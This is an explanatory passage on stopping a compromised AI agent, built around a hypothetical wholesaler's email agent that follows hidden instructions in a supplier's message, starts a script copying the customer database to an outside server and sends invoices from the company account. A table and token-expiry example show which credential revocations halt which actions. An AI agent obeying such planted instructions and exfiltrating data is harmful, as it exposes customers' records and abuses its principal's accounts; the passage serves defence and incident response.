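Suppose a wholesaler's agent handles email from suppliers. One message contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and starts a script that copies the customer database to an outside server. The agent also begins sending the supplier's invoices to customers from the wholesaler's email account.

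| What the wholesaler revokes | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| The model key | The agent's next decision | The copying, because the script needs no model |
| The database token | The copying | The emails |
| The email token | The emails | The copying |

The wholesaler should revoke the database token first. This stops the script and anyone else the agent has sent the token to. It works whether the agent uses Claude, a rented open-weight model or a copy on the wholesaler's own server.

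According to Okta's instructions, the wholesaler also has to revoke the token. Suppose the identity system issued a one-hour token at 10:00 and the script copies 2,000 records a minute. If an administrator disables the agent at 10:05 but forgets to revoke the token, the script can copy another 110,000 records before the token expires at 11:00.

Revoking credentials is even more important if agents share them. When Hugging Face revoked the credentials stolen in July, every agent that had a copy could no longer use them.

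Some harmful agents don't need anything that a victim could revoke. A scammer's agent can write to strangers from the scammer's own email account, and an agent that looks for weaknesses in public websites may not have to log in. If such an agent uses a hosted model, revoking its model key may be the quickest way to stop it. If it runs its own model on a rented server, the victim has to ask the hosting company to shut the server down.
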